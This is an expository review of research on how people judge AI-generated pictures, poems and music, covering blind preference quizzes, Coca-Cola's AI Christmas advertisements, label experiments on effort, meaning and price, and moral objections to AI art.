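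Read's argument predicts this pattern, but the general readers hardly agreed with one another about writing quality. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, while the trained readers reached 0.41. If ordinary readers shared a strong taste for kitsch, they should have agreed more often. In the same paper, readers preferred AI to expert human writers once the models had trained on copyrighted books, so a preference for human prose may depend on how the developers prepared the model. The group of trained readers was also small, with only 28 people.

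In music, blind preference seems to depend heavily on the age of the model. *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox* tested Jukebox, an early music generator from OpenAI, on 32 listeners who heard eight human and eight AI excerpts. They identified the source correctly 66% of the time and rated the human music more musical, 3.83 to 2.85. The researchers suspected that audible faults in the AI recordings gave some of them away.

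*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used songs that ordinary users had made with Suno, a recent commercial generator. This avoids the problem of researchers picking the best examples. Listeners heard one AI song and one human song and had to say which was which. They were right more often when the two songs were similar, and said they relied mainly on the singing and on technical flaws. Perhaps similar songs have fewer irrelevant differences to distract the listener. Because the experiment tested only detection, it doesn't show whether people would have preferred the Suno songs.

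### Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisements

Blind tests are artificial, but advertising offers a rare case of millions of people seeing the same AI-made work in ordinary life. In November 2024 Coca-Cola released an AI-generated remake of "Holidays Are Coming", its 1995 Christmas advertisement with the red trucks. The reaction online was hostile. MediaPost, a trade publication, quoted a top YouTube comment calling it "the most soulless commercial possible" and reported that Coca-Cola later hid the comments.

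The marketing company System1 tested the same Coca-Cola advertisement on a panel of viewers without telling them that AI had made it. System1 records viewers' emotional responses and turns them into a score from 1.0 to 5.9 stars, meant to predict an advertisement's effect on sales. The advertisement scored 5.9, and viewers mostly said they felt excited or uplifted. Typically only about 1% of advertisements reach five stars.

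Coca-Cola released a new version of the ad in 2025, full of animals. The studio Silverside AI reportedly assembled it from 70,000 generated clips. Critics attacked it again, but it again scored 5.9. System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* reports that a few viewers criticised the use of AI but the vast majority enjoyed a charming animated film.

Critics may have been a minority even on social media. Decision Marketing's *Coke AI ad triggers mass debate but most still love it* cites the analytics company Sprout Social, which counted 38,752 messages about Coca-Cola's 2025 advertisement and rated 61% of the sentiment as positive. The comments under a video are a poor guide to what its audience thinks, because people choose whether to comment and angry people probably have more reason to.

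The scores don't show that AI improved the advertisement or even left it unharmed. System1 did not test a conventionally filmed version of the same script, and 5.9 is the top of the scale, so a better film could not have scored higher. Viewers were also responding to the trucks, the music and thirty years of familiarity with the campaign. Vanessa Chin, an executive at System1, told MediaPost that Coca-Cola could have used the original campaign to reach people without the backlash.

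For the 2026 season, Coca-Cola at least partly moved away from AI-generated holiday ads. *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) describes new "Enjoy Joy" spots that show friends and families at seasonal activities. But the AI-made "Holidays Are Coming" came first in System1's ranking of British Christmas advertisements that December, according to Retail Times' *AI takes Christmas crown but human creativity dominates System1 final Christmas rankings* (2026). It was the only ad in the top ten made with generative AI. Nine brands reached the maximum score, so its lead was tiny.

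## Whether people who dislike AI art contradict themselves

Critics of AI art can seem to contradict themselves, since many people like AI pictures when they don't know the source. The usual evidence comes from Scott Alexander's picture quiz, in which 1,278 people gave AI art the lowest score out of five. According to Astral Codex Ten, these people still preferred AI pictures when they didn't know which were which, because their two most popular favourites were AI-made, as were half of their top ten. Landymore repeated the claim on the news site Futurism in *Even People Who Hate AI Art Appear to Actually Prefer AI Art*. Read quotes the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who wrote that "people who categorically dislike AI art are literally wrong".

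Half of a top ten is poor evidence of a preference, because 26 of the 50 pictures were AI-made and people voting with no regard to source would probably have produced about the same split. Chen and colleagues counted votes for all 50 pictures instead of only the top ten. Among the 1,106 people in the group who named a favourite and judged its source, 47% chose an AI-made picture. AI works made up 52% of the set, so the group's blind preference was 47 − 52 = −5 percentage points, a slight lean towards human art.

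Chance differences between respondents would move the 47% by about three points either way, so the lean is probably real for these 50 pictures, though a different set could reverse it. The claim that the harshest critics preferred AI art is therefore too strong. But nearly half of them chose an AI picture, which none would have done if they had recognised and rejected every one.

### Favourites and perceived authorship

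Chen and colleagues also found that people judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made only 54.6% of the time.

This gap could have dull causes. Some people say "human" more often than others do, and some pictures look human to almost everyone. To remove both, Chen and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. They fitted it to 453,865 judgments by 9,152 people. In words, it reads:

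Chance of judging a picture human-made = the person's general tendency + the picture's general appearance + a bonus if the picture is that person's favourite

Suppose a viewer calls only 40% of pictures human-made, while the average viewer calls 50% human-made. This viewer is looking at a landscape that 65% of people call human-made, 15 points above the average picture. Without the bonus for a favourite picture, the predicted chance that the viewer calls it human-made is 50 − 10 + 15 = 55%. Chen and colleagues estimated the bonus at 22.1 percentage points, so if the landscape is the viewer's favourite, the chance rises to about 77%.

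The bonus was positive for all 50 pictures, ranging from 5 to 38 points. Even for the ruined gateway, the picture people were least likely to think was human-made, 22% of those who named it their favourite thought a human had made it, compared with 9% of everyone else. At the other end, 96% of those who named the AI-made Paris street scene their favourite thought a human had made it, compared with 83% of everyone else. The bonus was also nearly the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) and human-made ones (22.4), so it can't simply reflect people loving good human paintings and correctly recognising them.

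How people tried to spot AI pictures made little difference to the bonus. It was 23.4 points among those who mainly looked for errors, such as misshapen hands, and 22.8 among those who described art as their job or greatest passion. It was much smaller, 7.4 points, only among people who described AI art that way, but there were just 63 of them. Chen and colleagues had not registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could have picked a flattering version, but their alternative calculations for the whole sample gave between 19 and 24 points.

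The regression doesn't show whether believing a human made a picture led people to love it, or the reverse. It controls for each person's general habits and each picture's general look, but not for a viewer's particular reaction to a picture, which could affect both answers.

### How many critics loved an AI picture they took for human

Among the people who gave AI art the lowest possible score, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite of the 50, and 80% of those believed that a human had made it. So 37.3% of the whole group (calculated from unrounded shares) had an AI-made favourite that they took for human work.

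The same calculation for the other groups gives similar results.

| Opinion of AI art | Chose an AI-made favourite | Blind preference, in points | Share of those who believed a human made it | Loved an AI picture they took for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 47% | −5 | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | +1 | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 55% | +3 | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | +8 | 64% | 39% |
| 5 (highest) | 60% | +8 | 56% | 34% |

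The last column barely changes because two trends cancel out. People with a better opinion of AI art chose AI pictures more often, but they were also less likely to mistake their choice for human work. For example, enthusiasts who loved the riverside café picture often knew or guessed that it was AI-made, which critics who loved it usually did not.

Part of the reason is that the two groups preferred different AI pictures. Of the other respondents, 54% thought the harshest critics' AI favourites were made by humans, compared with 38% for the warmest enthusiasts' AI favourites. Chen and colleagues also compared people with the same AI-made favourite, and found that the harshest critics were still about nine points more likely to believe a human had made it.

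A general inability to recognise AI art doesn't explain this, because the harshest critics were the most accurate group in the quiz overall, with 63.9% correct, compared with 60.3% for enthusiasts. Yet they identified their own AI-made favourites as AI only 20% of the time, while enthusiasts did so 44% of the time.

The order of the questions may help to explain the difference. People named a favourite after judging all 50 pictures, so a critic could have ruled out everything that looked like AI and chosen from the rest. The average respondent judged about 11 of the 26 AI pictures and 15 of the 24 human ones to be human, so roughly 42% of the pictures they believed to be human were AI-made. Of the favourites that the harshest critics believed to be human, 43% were AI-made. This comparison is rough, because the critics were a little more accurate than average and would have had slightly fewer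 AI pictures to choose from. But it fits the idea that they ruled out what they thought was AI, and that their choice among the rest depended little on who or what had made the pictures.

### Four explanations of the link

Chen and colleagues discuss four ways in which liking a picture and believing that a person made it could become linked.

One explanation is that believing a person made a picture makes people like it more, perhaps because they see care and meaning in it. If so, the bonus should be largest for people who care most about human makers, and it was 24.8 points among the harshest critics of AI art compared with 16.6 among the enthusiasts. Label experiments also show that beliefs about the maker can change ratings. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested 556 people and 13 AI models on literary passages and found that labels led evaluators to judge identical features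 in opposite ways, depending on who they thought had written the passage.

The influence could also run the other way, with people treating their own pleasure as evidence of a human maker. Chen and colleagues call this the "beauty-is-human" inference. If viewers believe that art needs a mind that feels and intends, and that machines lack one, then being moved by a picture is a reason to think a person made it. In the quiz, about 13% said their main strategy was to judge good or creative art as human, and one explained a guess with "i dont feel like ai would be this creative". When explanations mentioned merits such as beauty, soul or emotion, the guess was "human" 80% of the time. But only 1.7% of explanations mentioned such merits, so this evidence can't show how common the inference is among people who didn't spell it out.

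Alternatively, a shared cue in the picture may drive both answers. A person who knows a famous painting may love it and also know who painted it, but recognition isn't the main cause, because the bonus was 22.6 points among the 4,704 people who had seen none of the pictures before. Style may also matter, as someone who loves classical painting may call every classical-looking picture human. Chen and colleagues grouped pictures that the same people tended to call human, and compared each favourite only with others in its group. The bonus fell only to between 19 and 20 points. A cue that affects some viewers and not others is harder to exclude. Someone who senses an intention behind a picture may both like it more and think it human, and the quiz didn't measure that.

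Finally, people may want their answers to be consistent. A critic who has marked a picture as AI may feel awkward about naming it as a favourite. This pressure could work whichever question comes first, and researchers have found the link between the two answers in both orders. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Rebecca Chamberlain and others asked 65 people to rate the attractiveness of 60 images, half of them computer-generated, and to sort them into human-made and computer-generated. The researchers randomised which task came first, and the order made no difference. *Eyes can tell*, a study of implicit attitudes to AI art, suggests that viewers may already have formed their liking before they sorted the images. But people who wanted to be consistent would also have given matching answers in either order, so the result doesn't separate the two explanations.

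### Poems rated before the guess

People taking the picture quiz chose their favourite after guessing which pictures were AI-made, whereas readers in Porter and Machery's poetry experiment rated each poem before guessing whether a person or AI had written it. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the answers of the 230 readers who were not told the author. For each extra point out of seven that readers gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to judge it human. The figure was almost the same for AI poems (11.7) and human ones (11.4), and the same tendency held for all fourteen qualities that readers rated, from rhythm to wit.

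So the link doesn't depend on choosing a favourite from pictures already judged human. But asking for ratings first doesn't prove that readers decided how much they liked a poem before thinking about its author. The consent page told them that the study was about perceptions of authorship, so they may well have wondered who wrote each poem while reading it.

In the same experiment, readers rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI-generated. Porter and Machery told one other group that each poem was by a named poet and another that an AI program had written them all, and the group given poets' names rated the poems 0.81 points higher. The two gaps are close enough that belief about authorship alone could explain why readers gave higher ratings to poems they thought were human. The similarity could also be a coincidence, because the first gap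 comes from the same readers' guesses and the second from different readers who were told different things.

Max Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* (2026) that beliefs about authorship affect even blind tests, because people guess the author from the style and then prefer whatever they take for human. On this view, a preference test is really a second identification test. He thinks AI writing wins because people wrongly expect it to be strange and difficult, so they take smooth prose for human. If they learned that smoothness is the sign of AI, they might start to prefer clumsy prose.

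Read may be right that believing a person made a work adds to enjoyment, but this can explain only a little of the AI poems' lead. Readers judged AI poems to be human work 61% of the time and human poems 55% of the time. Even if believing that a person wrote a poem caused the whole 0.89-point gain, that six-point difference would raise the AI poems' average by only 0.06 × 0.89, or about 0.05 points. The AI poems led by 1.12 points, so most of their lead must come from something else, such as their being easier to understand. Read's account also has trouble explaining why students in Sydney preferred DALL-E 2's imitations of old paintings, because the researchers had not told them that AI was involved.

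Studies in other languages and media find the same link, including some in which people guessed first. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) cut Czech poems off partway and had GPT-4.5 write another stanza, which they left unedited. They showed 126 Czech speakers a mixture of these and the poets' own stanzas. On a scale from 0 to 4, readers rated the AI stanzas 2.0 on average and the human ones 1.4. But the stanzas they believed to be human averaged 2.3, and those they believed to be AI-generated averaged 1.0. Readers guessed the author just before rating each stanza, and the researchers say they can't tell which judgment influenced the other.

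In one music study, listeners preferred the human work. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 short melodies to 71 music students. Some came from a generator that a composer had built from his own songs, some were generated and then revised by hand, and some he wrote himself. The students gave the composer's own melodies 4.25 out of 7 and the generated ones 3.82. Yet even among the generated melodies, those that students attributed to a human scored higher, a difference the real source can't explain. The melodies varied in quality, though, and the main analysis adjusted for differences between listeners but not between individual melodies, so the students may simply have credited the better tunes to a person.

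### An experiment that could decide

To separate these explanations, researchers must change either how much people like a work or who they believe made it, while keeping the work the same. Label experiments change the belief and show that it can raise or lower liking. None of the studies above changed the liking to see whether the belief followed.

Chen and colleagues propose doing so with a well-known finding about moods. In 1983 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people in a bad mood say they are less satisfied with their lives, but that this effect disappears when they attribute the mood to an outside cause. Attributing a good mood to an outside cause did not have this result, so a version for pictures would probably work best with an unpleasant feeling. Researchers might play gloomy music to half the viewers of one painting, then ask all of them how much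 they like it and how likely it is that a person made it. If people use their feelings as evidence, the music should make them less confident that a person made the painting, and reminding them that the music may be affecting them should undo this. If liking a picture and believing a person made it are linked only because the belief raises liking, the reminder should change little.

The reminder might also make viewers more suspicious or attentive, which could itself change their guesses. Chen and colleagues therefore want a control group that gets an equally distracting but irrelevant message. Asking some viewers only about the maker, and not whether they like the work, would also remove the pressure to give matching answers.

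### Disliking a category and liking one picture

The critics' answers don't contradict each other, whichever explanation is right. Suppose a critic believes that no AI picture is any good, that the riverside café picture is good, and that a person painted it. The last belief is false, but it is consistent with the other two, so the critic is wrong about who made the picture without contradicting themselves. Among the harshest critics, 88% believed their favourite was human-made, so they had either made this mistake or chosen a picture that a person did make. About 12% named a favourite they believed was AI-made, compared with 36% of the most enthusiastic group.

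Even those 12% may have been consistent, because one outstanding picture does little to raise the average. Suppose a viewer rates one AI picture 9 out of 10, the other 25 AI pictures 3, and all 24 human pictures 7. The AI pictures average 3.2 and the human ones 7, so the viewer has good reason to say that AI art is bad, even though their favourite picture is by AI.

Some critics object mainly to how much AI art there is. Ilzo, the digital artist who criticised the gateway, compared it to a world where anyone can make an adequate meal for five cents, and friends keep inviting you to dinner and serving you a sweetened protein shake. Someone could enjoy one of these shakes and still hate what has happened to dinner parties. Ilzo's practical complaint was that image searches that used to turn up good pictures now mean sifting through bad ones. People taking a quiz of 50 hand-picked pictures don't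 have to do that sifting.

People can also enjoy a picture without admiring it as art. Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten essay, *Contra Everyone On Taste*, separates the immediate delight a work gives, such as the joy of hearing the "Ode to Joy", from the credit an artist earns for novelty and innovation. A viewer might enjoy the café picture for its light and colour but give AI art a low artistic score because the picture repeats what the Impressionists did 150 years ago. The quiz asked about AI art "on an artistic level", so the same person could consistently make both judgments.

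A reader who commented on Read's essay argued, more harshly, that people might well choose antifreeze in a blind taste test because it tastes sweet, but that this wouldn't mean they want to drink it. The comparison shows why a blind choice can't settle what people would want if they knew the facts. It proves less about AI art, because everyone agrees that antifreeze is poisonous, while people disagree about whether AI pictures do harm.

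Dalrymple's remark does apply to one kind of critic, the person who insists that no AI picture could ever appeal to them. If such a person's favourite picture turns out to be AI-made, they have to give up either that claim or their liking for the picture.

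## What changes when people are told that AI made a work

In a label experiment, researchers tell viewers who made a picture, often falsely. Much of the later work builds on studies that three research teams published in 2023. The simplest to follow is Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues' *Humans versus AI* (2023).

Bellaiche and colleagues used 30 AI-made paintings from ArtBreeder, a website for generating images. Half showed recognisable things and half were abstract. Each of the 149 participants saw all 30, and every painting was randomly labelled "human-created" or "AI-created", so the same painting could have different labels for different participants. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 on how much they liked it, how beautiful it was, how profound it was and how much money it would be worth. The researchers then compared each person's average ratings under the two labels.

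Random labelling spreads appealing and dull paintings roughly evenly across both labels, so a consistent gap must come from the label. This method only works if people notice the label, so the researchers also asked who was named on the label as each painting's maker. They discarded the 113 of 4,470 viewings in which people answered incorrectly.

Studies use different rating scales, so researchers often convert the label effect into a standard unit, called d:

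d = label effect ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically fall from their average. If a label lowers ratings by 0.2 points and the standard deviation is 1 point, d is 0.2. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Bellaiche and colleagues repeated the experiment with 148 new people and the same paintings. In both rounds, labeling a painting as human-made raised all four ratings, but by very different amounts.

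| What people rated | First experiment, d | Second experiment, points on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Profundity | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Worth in money | 0.61 | 0.52 |

*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reported four experiments with 1,708 people, who preferred the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. In one experiment people compared two paintings, and in another two pieces of music, with the AI label randomly assigned to one of the pair (UBC News, *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity*, 2023).

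Horton and colleagues ran six experiments with nearly 3,000 people. In the first, more than 70% of participants said they could not have told the AI images from the human ones without the labels. The team ran the first two experiments in 2017 and 2018, before DALL-E or Midjourney existed. People were already marking down AI-labelled art years before image generators threatened illustrators' jobs, so anger at the companies behind those generators can't fully explain the label effect.

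### Meaning and price fall more than beauty

The pattern in the table has held up in later work. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis. AI labels had a moderate effect on judgments of meaning, such as how profound or skilful a work seems. They had only a small effect on feelings such as liking, awe and the sense of beauty, and on judgments of visual features such as colour and brightness.

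The evidence for that last effect is the thinnest, with six studies compared with 26 or 27 for each of the others. The effect may also depend on how researchers present the pictures. In Horton and colleagues' first experiment, each person saw both labels, and the AI label lowered every rating, including how colourful the images seemed. In the second, 415 people each saw only one kind of presentation. Those who saw every image labelled as AI-made thought the images less skilful and less expensive than those who saw them unlabelled, but most of the other gaps disappeared. Someone who sees both labels will almost certainly realise what the study is about, and may lower every AI rating a little to be consistent.

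That second experiment also had a group who knew that some images were AI-made but not which ones. This group gave the images lower ratings for skill than people who heard nothing about AI. Suspecting that AI was used can therefore make viewers see less skill in a picture, even one that a person painted.

The size of the label effect varied between studies more than chance would explain. Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that the effect was stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries, and stronger among older people. Pictures of recognisable things lost less meaning under an AI label than abstract ones did, but lost more emotional appeal.

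The result for age seems to contradict Pew's finding that young adults object most. Both could be correct, because young people may object to AI art in principle without seeing a particular picture differently when told that AI made it. The meta-analysis also covers studies only up to September 2024, and young people's views may have hardened since. It compares studies with older participants to studies with younger ones, and many laboratory studies use students, so some of the apparent effect of age may come from the laboratory setting.

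### Looking and thinking

An AI label could change how people look at a picture or only how they judge it. Cunningham, Radvansky and Brockmole (2025), in *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, tested the first possibility by recording eye movements. They used DALL-E 2 to make 24 pictures of Bible stories, in styles from realism to Cubism, and showed each one for ten seconds to 92 students at the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana. Half the students believed that people taking a college course called "Picturing the Bible" had made the pictures, and the other half knew that AI had.

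The students then answered eleven questions about the pictures as a set. The average impression was 5.12 out of 7 in the group that believed students had made the pictures and 4.47 in the other group. The standard deviation was about 0.89 points, so the difference of 0.65 gives d = 0.73, which is large for this field. The paper reports d = 0.22, which doesn't fit its own means and standard deviations. The researchers chose religious art because a machine can't have faith, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for landscapes.

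Cunningham and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two groups of students in the number or length of the pauses their eyes made, how far their eyes moved between pauses, how often they blinked, how wide their pupils were, or the other eye measures they compared. Both groups spent about three and a quarter minutes in total looking at the pictures. An earlier study, *Eyes can tell*, had found that people looked about a third of a second longer at works they believed a person had made, but Cunningham and colleagues could not reproduce this.

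The method could have missed some differences. The students had to look at each picture for ten seconds, whereas in a gallery they might have walked past an AI picture. When the researchers later mapped where the students had looked, they found that those who believed a human had made the picture spent more time on faces. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so another study would need to test it.

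If people look at the pictures in the same way, the label probably affects how they interpret them. Wang and colleagues tested this in the second of three experiments, with 126 students and 30 AI-made paintings. One group kept a four-digit number in mind, saw each painting for half a second and then had 2.5 seconds to rate it. The other group looked at each painting for at least five seconds and was told to think about its meaning before rating it.

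| | Human label | AI label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rating | 5.39 | 5.27 | 0.11 |
| Careful rating | 5.24 | 4.79 | 0.45 |

Paintings labeled as human-made were rated 0.15 points lower by people who thought carefully than by people who judged quickly, and paintings labeled as AI-made were rated 0.48 points lower, so most of the label effect appeared when people had time to reflect. The instructions may account for part of this. The quick group was told to judge "visual appeal", while the careful group was told to consider the "intended creative meaning", which many people think AI pictures lack. A cleaner test would give both groups the same instructions and change only the time.

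Brain recordings are loosely consistent with these findings. *Neural correlates of evaluative bias against artificial intelligence* (2025) found more activity in the right angular gyrus, an area towards the back of the brain, when people viewed works labelled as human-made. The researchers suggest this may reflect deeper processing of meaning and emotion. But the angular gyrus is active in many kinds of thinking, so its activity can't show which kind took place.

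### Effort and story

Psychologists have several explanations for why the label matters. One is that people treat effort as a sign of quality. In 2004 experiments by Justin Kruger and others, cited by Bellaiche and colleagues, people thought more highly of poems, paintings and suits of armour when they believed these had taken more work. Viewers also assume that AI works fast. In Horton and colleagues' last experiment, people's estimates of the time a painting had taken were 77% lower when it was labelled as AI-made.

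In Bellaiche and colleagues' second experiment, labelling a painting as human work raised people's ratings of how much effort and time had gone into it, how easily they could imagine a story in it, how strongly it moved them and how personally meaningful it was. People also seemed to give a person more credit for effort than a machine. Each extra point of perceived effort went with 0.23 more points of liking for a painting labelled as human work, but only 0.11 for one labelled as AI work.

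The pattern was reversed for story. Each extra point for story was associated with 0.23 more points of liking when a picture was labelled as AI-made and 0.14 more when it was labelled as human-made. One of the researchers told PsyPost that people seem to engage with a picture by making up a story about it, and give it "bonus points" if AI made it. Perhaps viewers expect a human painting to suggest a story and are pleasantly surprised when an AI one does.

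When people gave two paintings the same marks for effort, story, emotion and meaning, they liked the one labeled as AI slightly more, unless they gave both the top mark for effort. So the label seems to lower liking mainly by making a painting seem less meaningful and as if it took less effort. But the researchers did not vary effort or story themselves, and people may give a painting higher marks for effort because they already like it. The researcher interviewed by PsyPost also said that the story analysis shows only a correlation.

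Better evidence comes from changing what people know about how a picture was made. Bellaiche and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Rebecca Chamberlain and others in which people disliked computer-made art less after watching robots physically produce it. This fits the idea that visible effort matters, but robots with arms look more like people than a computer does, so watching them may also have changed people's ideas about the maker.

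In real life, an AI label reveals little about how much effort went into a work. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and reported trying 624 prompts, according to Nautilus' *We're Biased Against AI-Made Art* (2023). A picture made with a single prompt would carry the same label.

### Human creativity and awe

Millet and colleagues think AI art disturbs people's view of what is special about human beings. They propose that the AI label makes a work seem less creative, so it inspires less awe, and people therefore like it less. Their measurements fit each step. The label's effect was stronger among people who agreed that creativity is uniquely human.

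Belief in human uniqueness explains why two people can react so differently to the same picture and label, which the effort account doesn't. But the researchers only measured this belief and did not change it, and people who hold it may differ in other ways, such as being more religious or knowing less about AI. A direct test would be to give some participants a persuasive article about creativity in animals or machines and see whether the label effect shrinks.

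General dislike of AI probably plays only a modest role in how people respond to an AI label. In Horton and colleagues' fifth experiment, with 709 people chosen to represent the US population, controlling for attitudes to AI left the label's effect unchanged. Among Cunningham and colleagues' students who knew the pictures were AI-made, opinions of AI had almost no correlation with opinions of the pictures, though this group had only 46 students. However, Bellaiche and colleagues found that the label had a smaller effect on ratings of profundity and worth among people who felt more positive about AI. The three studies used different pictures and partly different questions, so the role of attitudes to AI is unsettled.

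### The missing mind

A picture may also lose meaning under an AI label because viewers believe that nobody meant anything by it. Dolese (2026), in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, argues that people value an artwork as the trace of a human performance. From the finished object, they reconstruct a person who had an idea, struggled with the material and wanted to communicate something. They can't do this when a generator made the picture, so they may find it attractive but have no such person to connect it to. The article is theoretical and reports no new experiment.

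Cunningham and colleagues' questionnaire offers some support. Students who knew the pictures were AI-made found them less sincere, less moving and worse at communicating ideas, but did not reliably find them less beautiful or less immersive. Sincerity and communication both need someone who means something, while a sunset can be beautiful without anyone intending it. The students also gave the AI pictures clearly lower marks for "aesthetic value", which fits less well because it sounds like another word for beauty.

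Bianchi and colleagues review older research on human art that shows a similar pattern. Learning about the artist increases non-experts' understanding of a work and interest in it more than their pleasure in it. An AI label would then remove some of the reasons for interest but leave most of the pleasure.

Wang and colleagues' third experiment tested whether captions could help viewers find meaning in an AI-labelled picture. Half of the 127 participants saw 24 paintings with only a label. The others also read a caption of about 30 words with each painting, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers edited. The captions described what was visible and suggested what it might evoke, but never mentioned an artist, a program or anyone's intentions. For example, the caption for a painting of a lone figure in a snowy forest said the greys and bright flecks "may evoke stillness or longing".

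The captions significantly reduced the gap in liking between the two labels by making the AI-labelled paintings more interesting, not more pleasant at first sight. Viewers can therefore find meaning in a picture without believing that its maker put it there, as people do with clouds and landscapes. They may just lack a reason to start looking when a picture is labelled as AI-made. However, a caption may also suggest that somebody took the picture seriously enough to write about it, and the experiment can't rule out that this is what narrowed the gap.

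It is unclear whether captions would work outside a short experiment. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people judged stories and poems more harshly when they believed AI had written them, and in which this tendency was very hard to change.

### What people would pay

The AI label lowers the price people put on a work more than it lowers their other ratings. In Horton and colleagues' third experiment, 405 people were given a cover story about a private gallery where most paintings sold for $150. They saw two paintings, each credited to either a named artist or a program that "imagines and paints images entirely of its own accord", and said what the gallery should charge for each and what they would pay for it themselves. They valued both paintings less when the program was credited, although the label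 did not change how colourful or complex they found them.

In the sixth experiment, which used two new paintings, the AI label lowered the estimated value by 62%. A fall of that size would take a $150 painting to $57. Horton and colleagues' participants answered hypothetical questions and bought nothing, so the 62% is better evidence that the price falls than of how far it would fall in a real gallery. UBC News reports that participants in Millet and colleagues' research were also willing to pay more for works they believed people had made.

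Sensible buyers might pay less for an AI picture even if they thought it just as beautiful, because a generator can produce another in seconds and things that easy to replace tend to be cheap. This may be why people's judgments of worth fall so much further than their judgments of beauty, and it doesn't require any hostility to AI.

Showing human and AI works together makes the preference for human work easier to detect. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) compared two methods. In one experiment, 250 people rated works on a scale, and in the other, 102 people had to choose between two works. The results conflicted, and people showed a preference for human art, in both liking and value, when they had to choose. The researchers think choosing is closer to how people encounter art in real life. This is true of a shop that sells both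 kinds, but someone scrolling through a social media feed usually judges one picture at a time.

Comparison with AI art can also help human artists. In the third, fourth and fifth of Horton and colleagues' experiments, people saw two paintings, one after the other. They rated the second painting, labelled as made by a person, higher when the first was labelled as AI work than when it was also labelled as human work. In the fourth and fifth, the rating that rose was for creativity. AI pictures could therefore make the human pictures beside them look better, as long as the pictures are clearly labelled.

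In the sixth experiment, 527 people saw a painting labelled as a collaboration between a human artist and an AI program. On average, they valued it less than a painting labelled as human work and more than one labelled as AI work. They credited the human with 54% of the creative labour if they had first seen an AI-labelled painting, but with 37% if they had first seen a human-labelled one.

### Prejudice or a fair response

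Most of these researchers call the label effect a bias, a word that suggests a mistake. Guanzhong Du, one of Millet's co-authors, told UBC News that people should become aware of it and learn to appreciate AI's creativity. But Bellaiche and colleagues say one could just as reasonably call their "anti-AI bias" a "pro-human bias".

Bellaiche and colleagues cite two older experiments in which information about an object changed how much people liked it, apparently for different reasons. In one, people preferred wine when researchers falsely told them that it was expensive. Price is only a clue to how a wine tastes, so the drinkers were giving that clue more weight than what they could taste for themselves. In the other, by George Newman and Paul Bloom, people preferred artworks labelled as originals to artworks labelled as identical forgeries. Here the object's history seems to be part of what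 people value, since even a perfect copy isn't the thing the artist made.

People might rate a picture lower when it is labeled as AI-made because they treat the label as a clue to quality, or because they value effort and intention for their own sake. In the first case, they have no good reason to rely on the label when they can see the picture. In the second, the label gives them information they care about, and a lower rating is a fair response.

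Some of the evidence supports the comparison with wine. De Rooij's meta-analysis found a small effect on colour and brightness, which can't be a fair response to a painting's history because the painting is equally colourful whoever made it. The caption experiment is also hard to reconcile with the forgery comparison, because a caption that doesn't mention the maker shouldn't shrink a gap that comes from caring about the maker. In Haverals' study of literary passages, which compared Raymond Queneau's prose with GPT-4's versions, attributing a passage to a human gave it an advantage of 13.7 percentage points among human judges and 34.3 among AI models. Haverals suggests that the models absorbed a cultural prejudice from their training data. A language model has no attachment to human effort that would justify such a preference, so at least some of it is probably a learned association between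 "AI" and "worse".

Labeling a picture as AI-made mostly affects judgments that depend partly on how it was made, such as how much skill it took, whether it is sincere and what it is worth. A viewer who lowers their estimate of the painter's skill after learning that a generator made a painting has made a correct inference. Wang and colleagues, who look for ways to reduce the label's effect, accept that ethical objections to AI art are value judgments, not misunderstandings. An experiment that only tells viewers whether AI made a picture can't separate these objections from a feeling that AI pictures are empty.

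The forgery comparison also has limits. Unlike a forgery, an honestly labelled AI picture deceives nobody, and it need not copy a particular original. The comparison shows that caring about an object's history is ordinary and predates AI, but not that a picture should be judged worse because a machine made it. Information about the maker can also lead to prejudice. Cunningham and colleagues list studies in which an artist's nationality or disability changed how people judged the work, and few people would defend a lower rating for those reasons.

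People also need accurate information to respond fairly, and many experiments gave them a misleading account of AI art. Horton and colleagues described a program that paints entirely on its own, leaving out the person who writes the prompts and picks a result. Viewers who rated those paintings lower may have responded reasonably to an untrue description. In Dolan's article on the meta-analysis, de Rooij said that many studies present AI as an autonomous artist and may provoke stronger reactions than AI art would in practice, since artists usually use AI as a material. He is now repeating the research in galleries and museums, with AI presented the way artists use it.

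## Moral objections and whether facts change them

An AI label shows that a machine made the picture, but many objectors care more that developers trained the machine on artists' work without asking or paying them. A person could admire a generated picture and still object to it for this reason.

The complaint about training on artists' work combines two demands, consent and payment, and meeting one does not always meet the other. A developer who paid artists only after training might satisfy an illustrator who mainly wants payment but still anger one who wanted to be asked and might have refused at any price.

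### The protest against Christie's

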